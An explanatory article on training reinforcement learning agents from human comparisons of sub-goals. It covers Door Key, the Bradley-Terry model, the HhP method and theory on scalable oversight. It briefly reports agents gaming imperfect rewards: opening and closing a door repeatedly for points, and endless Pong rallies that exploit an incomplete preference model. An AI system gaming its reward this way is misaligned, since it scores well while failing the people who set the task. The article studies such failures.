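# Learning from human preferences over sub-goals in reinforcement learning

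## Reinforcement learning, preferences and sub-goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For many tasks nobody can write a good scoring rule, so researchers train the program on human judgements. Usually, a person compares two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. In learning from preferences over sub-goals, the person instead compares two intermediate targets, such as "get the key" and "go to the door", and picks the one the program should pursue next. These comparisons might take less of people's time and require less knowledge of the task.

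### The key, the door and the exit

Door Key, a small grid world from the MiniGrid collection of test environments, can illustrate the terms used in this section. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The first room contains a key, and the second contains the exit, a green square. The program has to pick up the key, unlock the door and walk to the exit.

The *agent* is the program that makes the decisions. A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. Farama's *Door Key* documentation lists seven actions, five of which have an effect here: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, and open or close a door. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, often expressed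 as probabilities. After every action, the environment returns a number called the *reward*. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward arriving t steps later counts only γ^t as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.

In Door Key, the reward for reaching the exit is 1 − 0.9 × (steps used / steps allowed). An agent that reaches it in half the allowed steps earns 0.55, and one that runs out of steps earns 0. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the agent earns nothing for taking the key or unlocking the door. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and random moves rarely lead to the key, then the door, then the exit. Until they do, every attempt scores 0, whether or not the agent picked up the key. According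 to Farama, the sparse reward is why the task is difficult for classical algorithms.

### Why people compare

One remedy is to write a richer reward. Suppose the designer adds a point each time the agent opens the door. The same action also closes it, so the agent may open and shut the door until time runs out and never visit the exit. That mistake is easy to fix in a grid world but much harder to avoid in more complex tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward for these tasks has to be a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

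Another remedy is for the agent to imitate a person's demonstration of the task. Anyone can steer an agent through Door Key, but few people can steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, point out that writing a reward and giving a demonstration both take training and skill that a person may lack. They compare such a person to a sports coach, who cannot perform at the athlete's level but can still give useful feedback.

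People can often recognise the better of two attempts at a task even if they couldn't perform the task well themselves. They could also score each attempt, say out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. The same reasoning has carried over to language models, where comparing two candidate answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

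An answer to a comparison question, or *label*, is an opinion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that people's labels are given under particular instructions and time pressure and are shaped by their cultural background, and that two reasonable people may disagree. A labeller may also favour the longer answer, or the more confident one even when it is wrong.

### Learning from clips

Several groups had trained agents on human preferences before 2017, mostly on small problems or with features that researchers had picked by hand. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks, on Atari video games and simulated robots. Agents in these settings need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no person can judge all of it, so the researchers separated learning the goal from learning the behaviour. People labelled a small sample, a neural network learned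 to predict their preferences, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. People judged about 0.1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

The procedure is a loop:

1. The agent acts under its current policy. The program cuts short stretches, or *trajectory segments*, out of the record. Each is a sequence of observations and actions.
2. A person watches two segments as clips of one or two seconds and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that the two are impossible to compare. This question is a *trajectory comparison*. The program stores the label, unless the person could not compare the clips.
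3. A neural network, the *preference model*, adjusts its scores to fit all the labels so far. (Much of the literature says "reward model".)
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, with the preference model's scores in place of the *environment reward*, the score that the task itself gives. The new policy produces new behaviour, from which the program cuts new clips.

In practice these steps run at the same time. The program trains several copies of the preference model and asks the person to compare the pairs of clips on which the copies disagree most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

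Collecting labels repeatedly during training matters a good deal. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the preference model captured only part of the task, and the agent exploited the gap. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

They also tried single frames instead of clips on the simulated robots, and would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. The preference model learned more from each longer clip, though less per frame. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. These findings are somewhat relevant to sub-goals, which people usually see as still images, but they do not carry over directly because a question about sub-goals asks people to judge where to go next rather than how good a single moment is.

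This formulation is still common nine years later. *RENEW* (2026), which applies preference learning to an agent's model of its world, describes pairwise preferences over trajectory segments as the typical form of human feedback.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Step 3 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. If the preference model gives option A the score r_A and option B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

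P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

A clip's score is the sum of the values that the preference model assigns to its steps. If the three steps of clip A have the values 0.5, 0.5 and 1, then r_A = 2. If clip B has a score of 1, the probability that the person picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A's score is three points higher.

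Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more. A label of "equally good" counts as half a choice for each option.

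Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, 0.73, as scores of 2 and 1, so no number of comparisons can tell the two pairs apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the scores to an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent trains on them. They liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

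Under the bare formula, the probability of the "wrong" answer shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but real people still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the prediction at 0.95.

The formula also applies when A and B are two answers from a chatbot, or two sub-goals that a person judges from the same starting state.

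### Agents with two levels

A *sub-goal* is an intermediate state for the agent to reach on the way to finishing its task. In Door Key, the three natural targets are holding the key, opening the door and standing on the exit. An agent that works with sub-goals splits its decisions between two policies. The *high-level policy* picks a sub-goal based on the current state. The *low-level policy* uses the state and that sub-goal to pick individual actions, such as turning, moving forward or picking up the key, until the agent reaches the sub-goal or the attempt ends. Then the high-level policy picks again.

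Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent of this kind, calling the high-level policy the "meta-controller" and the low-level policy the "controller". The low-level policy receives an internal reward whenever it reaches the current sub-goal, whether or not that helps with the task, so it can start learning long before the agent first completes the task. The high-level policy learns from the environment reward that accumulates while the low-level policy acts.

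They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first room is a harder version of the key-and-door problem. The player must climb down ladders, cross the room and reach a key for 100 points, then go back and open a door for another 300. A standard deep learning agent of the time scored 0. The two-level agent first practised reaching randomly chosen sub-goals for about 2.3 million steps. After roughly two million more steps with both levels learning together, it collected around 400 points per attempt. It had help from a custom detector, built by the researchers, which found the on-screen objects that served as sub-goals.

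Sub-goals help largely by reducing the number of decisions. With five actions to choose from at each step, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences of twenty actions, but three sub-goals can be ordered in only six ways. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* that hundreds of individual steps may shrink to a handful of high-level choices. People can also understand and correct a choice like "reach the stairs", whereas the forces at a robot's joints mean little to an observer.

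According to the survey, however, sub-goals that fit the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. It gives the example of a robot whose fixed skill for opening doors fails on a door that sticks, where a more flexible policy might have found how to push and jiggle it open.

Using two levels does not remove the problem of sparse reward either. Unlike Montezuma's Revenge, Door Key gives no reward for picking up the key, so a high-level policy that sends the agent to the locked door first gets the same zero as one that correctly starts with the key but makes a mistake later. Only one of the six orders works, and the agent has to find it by chance, whereas most people already know that keys open doors. *Hierarchical learning from human preferences and curiosity* (Bougie and Ichise, 2021) identifies the difficulty of ordering sub-tasks when the task gives little reward as a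 weakness of two-level agents.

### Two questions about one moment

Early in training, the agent might stand in the middle of the first room, facing the locked door, with the key in a corner behind it.

For a trajectory comparison, a person watches two clips. In one, the agent turns round and takes two steps towards the corner, and in the other it takes two steps towards the door. The better clip is the one in which the agent heads for the key, but the person has to notice the key, work out where the agent is going and judge its route from a small part of it. Many pairs would be harder to judge, such as one where the agent turns on the spot in one clip and walks into a wall in the other. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the two clips generally did not start from the same state. Each label covers only a handful of actions.

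For a *sub-goal comparison*, the person sees a picture of the current state and two more pictures, one of the agent at the key and one of the agent at the door, and chooses where the agent should go next. If the person picks the key, that label applies to the whole trip, however many actions it takes, and doesn't specify the route. In the version that Bougie and Ichise use to train their agent, HhP, the person can again call the options equal or decline to compare them.

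They argue that the sub-goal question is quicker to answer and needs less skill, and that the agent has to ask it less often. They say it reduces the feedback needed by "several orders of magnitude" relative to trajectory comparisons. Bougie's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Improved Cognitive Capabilities*, uses the same phrase for the reduction in both feedback and interactions with the environment.

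The three parts do not all compare sub-goal preferences with the same alternative. Bougie and Ichise argue for speed on the grounds that comparing two sub-goals is faster than coming up with the best one unaided, and they argue for lower skill mainly by contrast with demonstrations. Neither argument applies to people comparing clips, who do not have to invent or demonstrate anything. Clip comparisons also require little skill already. The labellers in the main experiments of Christiano and colleagues were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. To improve on clip comparisons, sub-goal comparisons have to be quicker than judging a clip of a second or two, and manageable for people who know even less than those contractors did.

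## How sub-goal comparisons train an agent

HhP ("hierarchical human preferences") trains a preference model on people's answers about sub-goals. The model scores each sub-goal that the high-level policy chooses, and the agent adds this score to the high-level policy's task reward. People have no direct influence on individual actions. Each sub-goal has its own low-level policy, which learns the actions by trial and error, aided by a *curiosity bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states that are unfamiliar to the agent.

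Training runs in episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Afterwards, the agent asks a person its questions, retrains the preference model, looks for new sub-goals and retrains the high-level policy.

### A precursor: comparing outcomes

Asking people about results, and leaving the movements to the robot, is older than HhP. In *Sample and Feedback Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Pinsler, Akrour and colleagues (2018) designed a two-level learner for robot grasping. The upper level picks a type of grasp and a place to grip the object. The lower level picks ten numbers that set the position and orientation of the hand. The person doesn't have to consider those ten numbers. A function that the researchers wrote by hand reduces each attempt to three numbers, which measure how far the object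 moved sideways, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. One model learns preferences over these outcomes, and a second uses the first model's scores to predict how good a grasp will be before the robot tries it.

Pinsler and colleagues tested whether the reduction helps using a simpler task, in which a simulated arm had to throw a ball at a target from the left or right side of a hilly landscape. After 500 throws, the learner picked the correct side 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a version that learned preferences directly over the arm's joint settings. They also made the learner skip any question whose expected gain fell below a threshold. Over 200 throws, raising the threshold cut the number of questions from about 60 to about 10, while the average reward fell only from about 2.05 to 1.85.

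In these experiments, a program rather than a person produced the answers, using a known reward function with some random noise, so the results don't show how easily people can compare outcomes. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a 2019 survey, describes the approach as a natural extension of hierarchical imitation, in which a person has to supply the correct high-level choice. In this approach, the person compares two finished attempts, whereas in HhP the person judges where the agent should go next.

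### The question and its four answers

Bougie and Ichise gave people five seconds to look at the pictures and choose one of four answers: the first sub-goal, the second, equal, or unable to compare.

The preference model takes an image of the state s and an image of a sub-goal g, and returns a score p(s, g) for pursuing g from s. Because each sub-goal is represented by an image rather than an identification number, the model can score a new sub-goal as soon as the agent finds it. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores of two sub-goals into the probability that a person prefers the first, written P(g₁ preferred to g₂).

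A clip's score is a sum over its steps, but a sub-goal has just one score, which stands for the whole trip. Training minimises the average penalty over the N stored labels:

L = −(1/N) × Σ [v₁ × log P(g₁ preferred to g₂) + v₂ × log P(g₂ preferred to g₁)]

Here v₁ is 1 if the person picked the first sub-goal and 0 otherwise, and v₂ is 1 if they picked the second and 0 otherwise. If the person answers "equal", both are 0 and the pair adds nothing to the sum. If the person cannot compare the two, the program discards the pair. Both kinds of answer still count toward the *query budget*, the largest number of labels the agent may request during training.

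Christiano and colleagues' loss instead counts a tie as half a choice for each option. Suppose the model gives two sub-goals scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the person calls them equal. The penalty is 0.72, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 only when the scores are equal, so training pulls them together. HhP's loss, as printed, does not do this, so if a room held two keys that both opened the door, the agent could earn a bigger bonus for one than for the other even if people called them equal every time. *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a later method that also learns from sub-goal comparisons, again counts a tie as half a choice for each option.

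### A ceiling of 0.73

The last layer of HhP's preference model is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Two scores can therefore differ by at most 1, and the highest probability that the formula can produce is

exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73

The lowest is 0.27. Bougie's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the method, describes the last layer as a softmax. A softmax also keeps its outputs between 0 and 1, so the ceiling is the same. This ceiling also applies to *MENTOR*, whose learned score has the same range.

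Suppose a hundred people all say that the agent should fetch the key before it heads for the exit. The preference model can give that answer a probability of at most 0.73. It can still learn that the key is better by giving it the higher score, but it cannot capture the full strength of the preference. Whether 80% or 100% of people choose the key, the best fit is a score of 1 for the key and 0 for the exit.

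The ceiling also allows for human error, and much more generously than Christiano and colleagues do when they assume that 10% of answers are random. HhP's formula implies that more than a quarter of people would get even the most obvious question wrong. This helps because a single mistaken label adds at most 1.31 to the loss, so it cannot shift the scores very far.

The ceiling becomes a bigger problem with more sub-goals, because all their scores must fit in the same range. If people consistently prefer the key to the door and the door to the exit, the best-fitting scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the predicted probability of preferring a sub-goal to the one ranked just below it drops to 0.62. With ten equally spaced sub-goals, it is 0.53, which is close to chance. Small errors in the scores could then swap neighbours in the ranking.

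### The reward for choosing a sub-goal

When the high-level policy picks sub-goal g in state s, it receives the reward

r = 0.7 × R + 0.3 × p(s, g) / σ

R is the environment return, the reward the agent receives from the task while the low-level policy pursues g. The preference model's scores drift during training, so HhP divides them by σ, a running estimate of their spread. To compute σ, the program sums the scores over stretches of 64 steps, discounting later ones by a factor of 0.99 per step, and takes the standard deviation of the totals.

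Bougie and Ichise give the agent a bonus for pursuing the sub-goal that people prefer, rather than forcing it to, because people make mistakes and may not know the best route. An agent that had to follow these preferences could never do better than its labellers. With a bonus, the high-level policy can try an unpopular sub-goal and learn to choose it if it earns enough return.

This argument holds only if the task gives some reward. In Door Key, the preference score alone guides the agent until it first reaches the exit, so experience cannot correct a wrong label before then. A task with no environment reward, such as scrambling an egg, lacks the safeguard entirely. Zhou and colleagues, like Christiano and colleagues, do without it even when the task has a reward, and train their high-level policy on the learned score instead.

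The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 alone don't show how much each term influences the result, because the terms are on different scales. The reward in Door Key never exceeds 1, but the key in Montezuma's Revenge is worth 100 points. If those points entered the formula unscaled, the return would far outweigh any preference.

HhP divides the scores by their spread but does not subtract their average, so the bonus for every choice of sub-goal is positive. As a result, a route with many sub-goals can collect more bonus than a direct one. Rescaling the scores to an average of zero, as Christiano and colleagues do, gives below-average choices a negative bonus.

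### Choosing which questions to ask

A person cannot compare sub-goals after every decision, so HhP limits its queries to sub-goals that the high-level policy chose during the last episode and for which the preference model's score is uncertain.

To measure this uncertainty, HhP uses *dropout*, a technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units. The program runs the same state and sub-goal through the preference model 500 times, and in each pass every unit has a 10% chance of being off. The uncertainty is the variance of the 500 scores:

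c(s, g) = average of (score in one pass − mean score)²

The scores should vary less from pass to pass when the model has been trained on many similar cases. The agent queries the human when the variance exceeds a threshold of 0.26 in MiniGrid, or 0.42 in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

Bougie and Ichise object that training several copies of the preference model, as Christiano and colleagues do, takes a lot of computation. They also report that the copies gave less accurate estimates when there were very few labels. Dropout needs only one model, and the 500 passes can run at the same time.

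However, the published thresholds do not fit the published formula. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, which happens when half the values are 0 and half are 1. The thresholds, 0.26 and 0.42, are both higher than that, so an agent that applied the rule to the raw scores would never ask a question. The thresholds may refer to standard deviations, which can go up to 0.5, but the researchers also tried a threshold of 0.60 when they tuned the method, which would still be too high. The thresholds may instead refer to scores already divided by σ, which works only if σ is below about 0.98 in MiniGrid and 0.77 elsewhere. Anyone rebuilding HhP would have to work out which quantity the threshold applies to, since it determines how many questions people have to answer.

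Another weakness is that the variance measures uncertainty about one sub-goal's score, whereas the person compares two. The key's score might range from 0.4 to 0.9 across the 500 passes and still be higher than the door's in every pass. A label would then teach the model little about their order. Christiano and colleagues measure how much copies of the model disagree about the winner, which is closer to the uncertainty that the person's answer will resolve.

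For each query about a sub-goal, HhP selects an alternative from the others in memory (nine candidates if there are ten sub-goals). It uses the high-level policy's second choice in that state, on the reasoning that even an unsure policy has usually learned to rule out very unlikely options. This rule appears in the journal paper but not in the earlier thesis. Early in training, the policy has learned very little, so its top two choices may both be poor. The person can then pick the better one, call them equal or decline to answer, but cannot propose a third. Bougie and Ichise suggest that a future version should request a new sub-goal from the person when none of the existing ones is right.

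After each episode in which the agent makes at least one query, the preference model trains for four passes over all the stored labels. Once the agent has used all its allowed queries, it continues to train on the preference model's scores.

### Learning to reach a sub-goal

The low-level policies learn without human labels. At each step, the policy for the current sub-goal receives

- +1 if the agent has reached the sub-goal,
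- −1 if the attempt has ended without reaching it,
- 0 otherwise,

plus 0.5 times the curiosity bonus. HhP takes the signal that an attempt has ended from the environment itself, which normally gives it at the end of an episode. A hopeless sub-goal can therefore use up all the remaining time.

HhP uses the curiosity bonus because a distant sub-goal creates the same sparse-reward problem as a distant exit. It calculates the bonus with *random network distillation*, which uses two neural networks. The first has fixed, random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers. The second is trained to predict that list. The bonus is the second network's prediction error, which is large for observations the agent has rarely encountered and shrinks with repeated visits.

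Older curiosity methods reward an agent for failing to predict what happens next. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing random pictures, because it will never learn to predict them. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the error in predicting that output eventually falls on a limited set of pictures.

All the low-level policies share one curiosity model. If the agent has already explored a corner on its way to the key, the policy for the door gets only a small bonus for exploring that corner again.

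Bougie and Ichise trained agents on six Atari games with preferences alone, with curiosity alone and with both. Curiosity sped up the training of the low-level policies but had a limited effect on final scores. Preferences improved the scores much more, which is consistent with their role in guiding the order of the sub-goals. That order matters more as the agent gets better at reaching each sub-goal.

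A novelty bonus can also distract a policy from its sub-goal. Zhou and colleagues, who found HhP hard to train to a stable result, therefore use two low-level policies. One explores and collects the bonus, while the other learns from the same experience without the bonus.

### Finding new sub-goals

Most earlier two-level agents relied on a person to specify the sub-goals. HhP can add its own through *curiosity-driven sub-goal discovery*. This method is based on the observation that in Montezuma's Revenge, the curiosity bonus tends to jump when the agent does something important, such as picking up an object or getting past an obstacle. But the bonus can also jump when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state once by accident, so HhP looks for states that used to be unfamiliar and have since become familiar.

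Every 15,000 steps, the program saves a copy of the curiosity model, and it keeps the latest four. For each state in the last episode it calculates

ρ(s) = average over the four copies of (current error − copy's error)

A strongly negative ρ means that the state's novelty has fallen. A square next to the starting point has a ρ close to 0, because its novelty was already low when the program saved the oldest copy. A state that the agent has visited only once also has a ρ close to 0, because its novelty is still high under all the models.

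A state becomes a sub-goal if its ρ is among the lowest 5%, the agent has visited it several times, and its image differs enough from the image of every existing sub-goal. HhP compares the images using a standard similarity measure based on brightness, contrast and structure, and requires a value below 0.5. The new sub-goal gets its own low-level policy with random initial weights. The researchers set no limit on the number of these policies because the agent tended to forget earlier skills when there was a limit.

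In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the discovered sub-goals looked much like those an expert had drawn up, including the key, though there were more of them. Bougie and Ichise made that comparison only visually, but they also measured performance against randomly discovered sub-goals, averaging over ten runs. The average score in Montezuma's Revenge was 19,914 with the discovery method and 12,698 with random sub-goals. In a task where a simulated robot arm picks up a box and moves it to a target, the success rates were 97% and 39%, respectively. So the choice of sub-goals matters a great deal even when people rank them, and in the robot task their preferences could not make up for a poor set of options.

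The agent has to reach a state several times before that state can become a sub-goal. In Door Key, an agent that starts with no sub-goals cannot ask a person whether to open the door until it has found the key and opened the door by itself. The person already knows that keys open doors but has no way to tell the agent before then. Human preferences can rank known sub-goals, but the agent has to find them through curiosity first, unless a designer supplies them at the start.

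### One full cycle in Door Key

The following example uses HhP's published settings for MiniGrid, but the scores, errors and probabilities are invented. The agent stands in the middle of the first room with the key in a corner behind it, and its memory contains images of three sub-goals: holding the key, opening the door and standing on the exit. The running spread σ is 0.4.

1. The high-level policy gives the door a probability of 50%, the key 30% and the exit 20%. It picks the door.
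2. The low-level policy for the door walks up to it and cannot open it. Time runs out after 100 steps. The policy receives −1 for failing. The curiosity error averaged 0.01 per step, which adds 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5, for a total of −0.5. The environment return is 0.
3. The program runs the starting state and the image of the open door through the preference model 500 times. The mean score is 0.6 and the variance is 0.05. If the threshold applies to scores divided by σ, the relevant variance is 0.05 / 0.4² ≈ 0.31. This exceeds 0.26, so the agent asks a question. The rival is the high-level policy's second choice, the key.
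4. The person picks the key. The preference model had given it a score of 0.5, so it had put the probability of this answer at 0.48, and the penalty is 0.74. After retraining, the key scores 0.8 and the door 0.3. The probability rises to 0.62 and the penalty falls to 0.47.
5. The high-level policy trains on the new scores. In this state, the bonus for choosing the key is now 0.3 × 0.8 / 0.4 = 0.6, up from 0.375. The bonus for the door is 0.225, down from 0.45. Neither choice has brought any return, so the policy shifts towards the key.
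6. In a later episode the agent fetches the key, opens the door and reaches the exit in half the allowed steps, which pays 0.55. If the exit's score at that point is 0.9, the reward for choosing it is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 1.06. Over many updates, part of this value passes back to the earlier choices of the door and the key.
7. The agent now often walks through the doorway. The current curiosity error there is 0.1, and the four saved copies give 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so ρ is −0.5. If that is among the lowest 5% and the image is different enough from the other three, "standing in the doorway" becomes a fourth sub-goal.

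With the numbers in step 5, experience can correct advice that leads to failure but not advice that merely wastes time. The key's bonus is 0.375 higher than the door's, so going to the door first would have to bring in 0.375 / 0.7 ≈ 0.54 more return to make up for it. In Door Key, this is roughly the difference between failing and finishing in half the allowed steps. Suppose the door is already unlocked in some episodes and people still say "key" out of habit. Skipping the key might let the agent finish in 30% of the allowed steps instead of 50%, but that would add only 0.18 to the return, so the agent would keep fetching the key first.

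### What the designer has to supply

HhP needs less preparation than an agent with a complete set of hand-made sub-goals, but someone still has to set up several things for each kind of task.

| | MiniGrid | Simulated robot arm | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for reaching a sub-goal | current state matches the sub-goal | distance to the goal is 0.05 or less | at least 20% of the pixels in a set box change |
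| Query threshold | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Query budget | 50 to 200 | 750 | 3,000 |

The test for reaching a sub-goal matters most, because the low-level policy's main reward depends on it. In a grid world, the program can compare two states directly. The Atari test is much cruder, and an enemy moving through the box could change enough pixels for the test to wrongly count the sub-goal as reached. Bougie and Ichise list reliance on such tests as a limitation of the method and suggest that an agent might learn the tests.

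The similarity threshold determines which states count as distinct sub-goals. The researchers report that a value of 0.5 worked on most of their tasks, though it took some tuning. Two images of the same room, one with the door locked and one with it open, may differ in only a few pixels. If the threshold is set so that they count as duplicates, the open-door state will not be stored in memory, even though opening the door is an essential step.

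Each sub-goal also needs an image that a person can understand at a glance. A picture of "holding the key" shows the agent on a particular square, facing a particular way, so the person has to guess which details matter. The program's test for the sub-goal also depends on which details matter. If it requires an exact match, an agent that picks up the key from the opposite side has not reached the sub-goal. No single image could represent goals such as "drive smoothly" or "avoid the wet floor on the way".

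The images also do not show how hard a sub-goal is to reach. Zhou and colleagues expect people to favour sub-goals close to the end of the task, which an agent cannot reach early in training. Their method therefore estimates how many steps away each sub-goal is and penalises the high-level policy for choosing one beyond a certain distance. This limit grows as the low-level policy succeeds more often. HhP has no such limit. It adds only states that the agent has visited several times, which rules out impossible ones. But a state that the agent has reached a few times by chance may still be far beyond what its new low-level policy can reach on purpose.

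## Theory: what comparisons at each level can reveal

In HhP, people compare only sub-goals, and the agent learns the actions by trial and error. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many labels this can save. Proofs about learning from comparisons also show that comparing sub-goals cannot reveal some things people care about, however many labels they give, and that comparing different ways of reaching one sub-goal cannot reveal others.

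### Counting answers

A two-way answer can at best halve the list of possibilities, so it carries at most one bit of information, whether the person is comparing sub-goals or clips. Comparing sub-goals can therefore take fewer questions only if there are fewer of them to rank. HhP allows four answers, so each could carry up to two bits, but it learns only when the person picks one of the sub-goals.

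In a task of 1,000 steps with a sub-goal every 50 steps, the high-level policy makes 20 choices. If each choice is among ten sub-goals, fully ranking those ten takes at least 22 comparisons, because they have 3,628,800 possible orders and 21 answers can distinguish only 2^21, or about 2.1 million. Finding the best one takes only nine comparisons, because each of the other nine has to lose once.

If the program had to find the best sub-goal separately at each of the 20 choices, it would need 180 comparisons. Finding the best of five actions at each of the 1,000 steps would take 4,000, about 22 times as many. That difference is well short of the "several orders of magnitude" that Bougie and Ichise claim.

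These figures assume that people never make mistakes. If 5% of answers are wrong, as Christiano and colleagues' assumption about random answers implies, each answer carries at most 0.71 bits, and the full ranking takes about 31 comparisons. If 27% are wrong, as HhP's formula implies for even the easiest questions, each answer carries at most 0.16 bits, and the ranking takes about 136 comparisons.

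The program also has to choose its questions well. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares random questions with ones chosen based on earlier answers. Ten sub-goals form 45 pairs, and drawing pairs at random takes about 198 comparisons on average to cover them all. A program that sorts the sub-goals as answers arrive needs far fewer, but it must wait for each answer before asking the next question. The answers must also be reliable and must not form a cycle in which the key is preferred to the door, the door to the exit, and the exit to the key.

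A score can carry more information than a comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti et al., 2025) trains an agent on a grade that a person gives at the end of each episode. "Multi-level" refers to the grades, not to a hierarchy of sub-goals. A ten-point grade could carry up to 3.3 bits, but people find it harder to score consistently than to compare.

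Counting options this way treats each one as unrelated to the others, which exaggerates how much labelling trajectory comparisons require. A preference model that learns from a few clips that hitting walls is bad can give a lower score to every other clip in which the agent hits one. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses a method called REGIME, in which the agent explores the environment without labels before people compare trajectories. The number of labels needed depends on the length of the task and the complexity of the reward, but not on the complexity of the environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, the labels only have to determine ten weights, however many action sequences are possible. Sub-goals may therefore save much less labelling than the factor of 22 suggests.

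### A limit on what people can judge

Sub-goals may also help by cutting long behaviour into pieces short enough for a person to judge. Yan and Lipton (2024) build their theory on this idea in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide a task into Hh high-level choices, each followed by Hl low-level steps, and assume that a person can reliably judge only outputs up to the larger of these two lengths. In the 1,000-step task, Hh is 20 and Hl is 50, so under this assumption a person can reliably judge a plan of 20 sub-goals or a trip of 50 steps, but not the whole attempt.

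The running example is a long essay. The high-level policy chooses the arguments, and the low-level policies write them out. A reader can assess the outline, or one written-out argument, more easily than the whole essay.

Using two levels limits how short the pieces can be. Hh × Hl has to equal 1,000, so the larger of the two is at least 32. If people could follow only 20 items at a time, the task would need a third level.

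The theory assumes that the sub-goals are given by a known *goal function*, which specifies, for each high-level choice in each state, the state the agent should reach. Yan and Lipton also assume *reachability*, meaning that for every sub-goal, some low-level policy reaches it with certainty within Hl steps. They argue that people often know good sub-goals already. For example, writers start from outlines, and mazes consist of rooms.

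Reachability is a strong assumption. In Door Key, an agent without the key can open the door within 50 steps only if it has time to fetch the key first. HhP does not guarantee that the sub-goals it discovers are reachable, though Zhou and colleagues impose a distance limit to try to ensure this in practice. Small failure rates also compound over a long plan. An agent that reaches each of 20 sub-goals 95% of the time completes the whole sequence only 36% of the time.

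With reachability, the high-level policy can plan as if each choice led to a known state, even while the low-level policies are still learning. To train the low-level policies to reach that state, Yan and Lipton add a large bonus for reaching it. In the 1,000-step task, the bonus is at least 2,000 points, while the reward along a 50-step trip is at most 50, so a better trip is almost never worth a greater risk of missing the sub-goal. When the feedback consists of comparisons, Yan and Lipton assume that instructions can make labellers put enough weight on reaching the sub-goal, but they do not test this on people.

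### Why low-level answers cannot rank sub-goals

If people could give accurate numerical scores, they would only need to score the low-level trips. The program could add up the scores for any plan, and Yan and Lipton prove that it would learn a good high-level policy without asking about sub-goals. Comparisons, by contrast, reveal only the differences between scores.

Suppose a robot can drive to the kitchen or the workshop, either smoothly or jerkily. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value each trip.

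| Trip | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, smooth | 3 | 1 |
| Kitchen, jerky | 2 | 0 |
| Workshop, smooth | 1 | 3 |
| Workshop, jerky | 0 | 2 |

Ana wants the robot in the kitchen, and Ben wants it in the workshop. Suppose the program only asks them to compare ways of driving to a given room. Both value the smooth trip one point more, so under the Bradley-Terry formula each picks it with probability 0.73. However many of these labels the program collects, it cannot tell whether the robot belongs to Ana or Ben. If it sends the robot to the kitchen, Ben loses two points each time, and if it sends the robot to the workshop, Ana loses two points each time.

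Yan and Lipton's proof has the same structure. They construct two tasks that produce identical low-level labels but have different best sub-goals. Any deterministic learning program therefore makes the same high-level choice in both tasks and is wrong in one. Collecting more low-level labels does not change the size of the loss.

A question that compares the two rooms solves the problem. Ana prefers the smooth trip to the kitchen over the smooth trip to the workshop with probability 0.88, and Ben does so with probability 0.12, so a few answers are enough to tell them apart. The question could show two sub-goals or two clips, so ordinary trajectory comparisons can also avoid this limitation when the two clips come from trips to different rooms.

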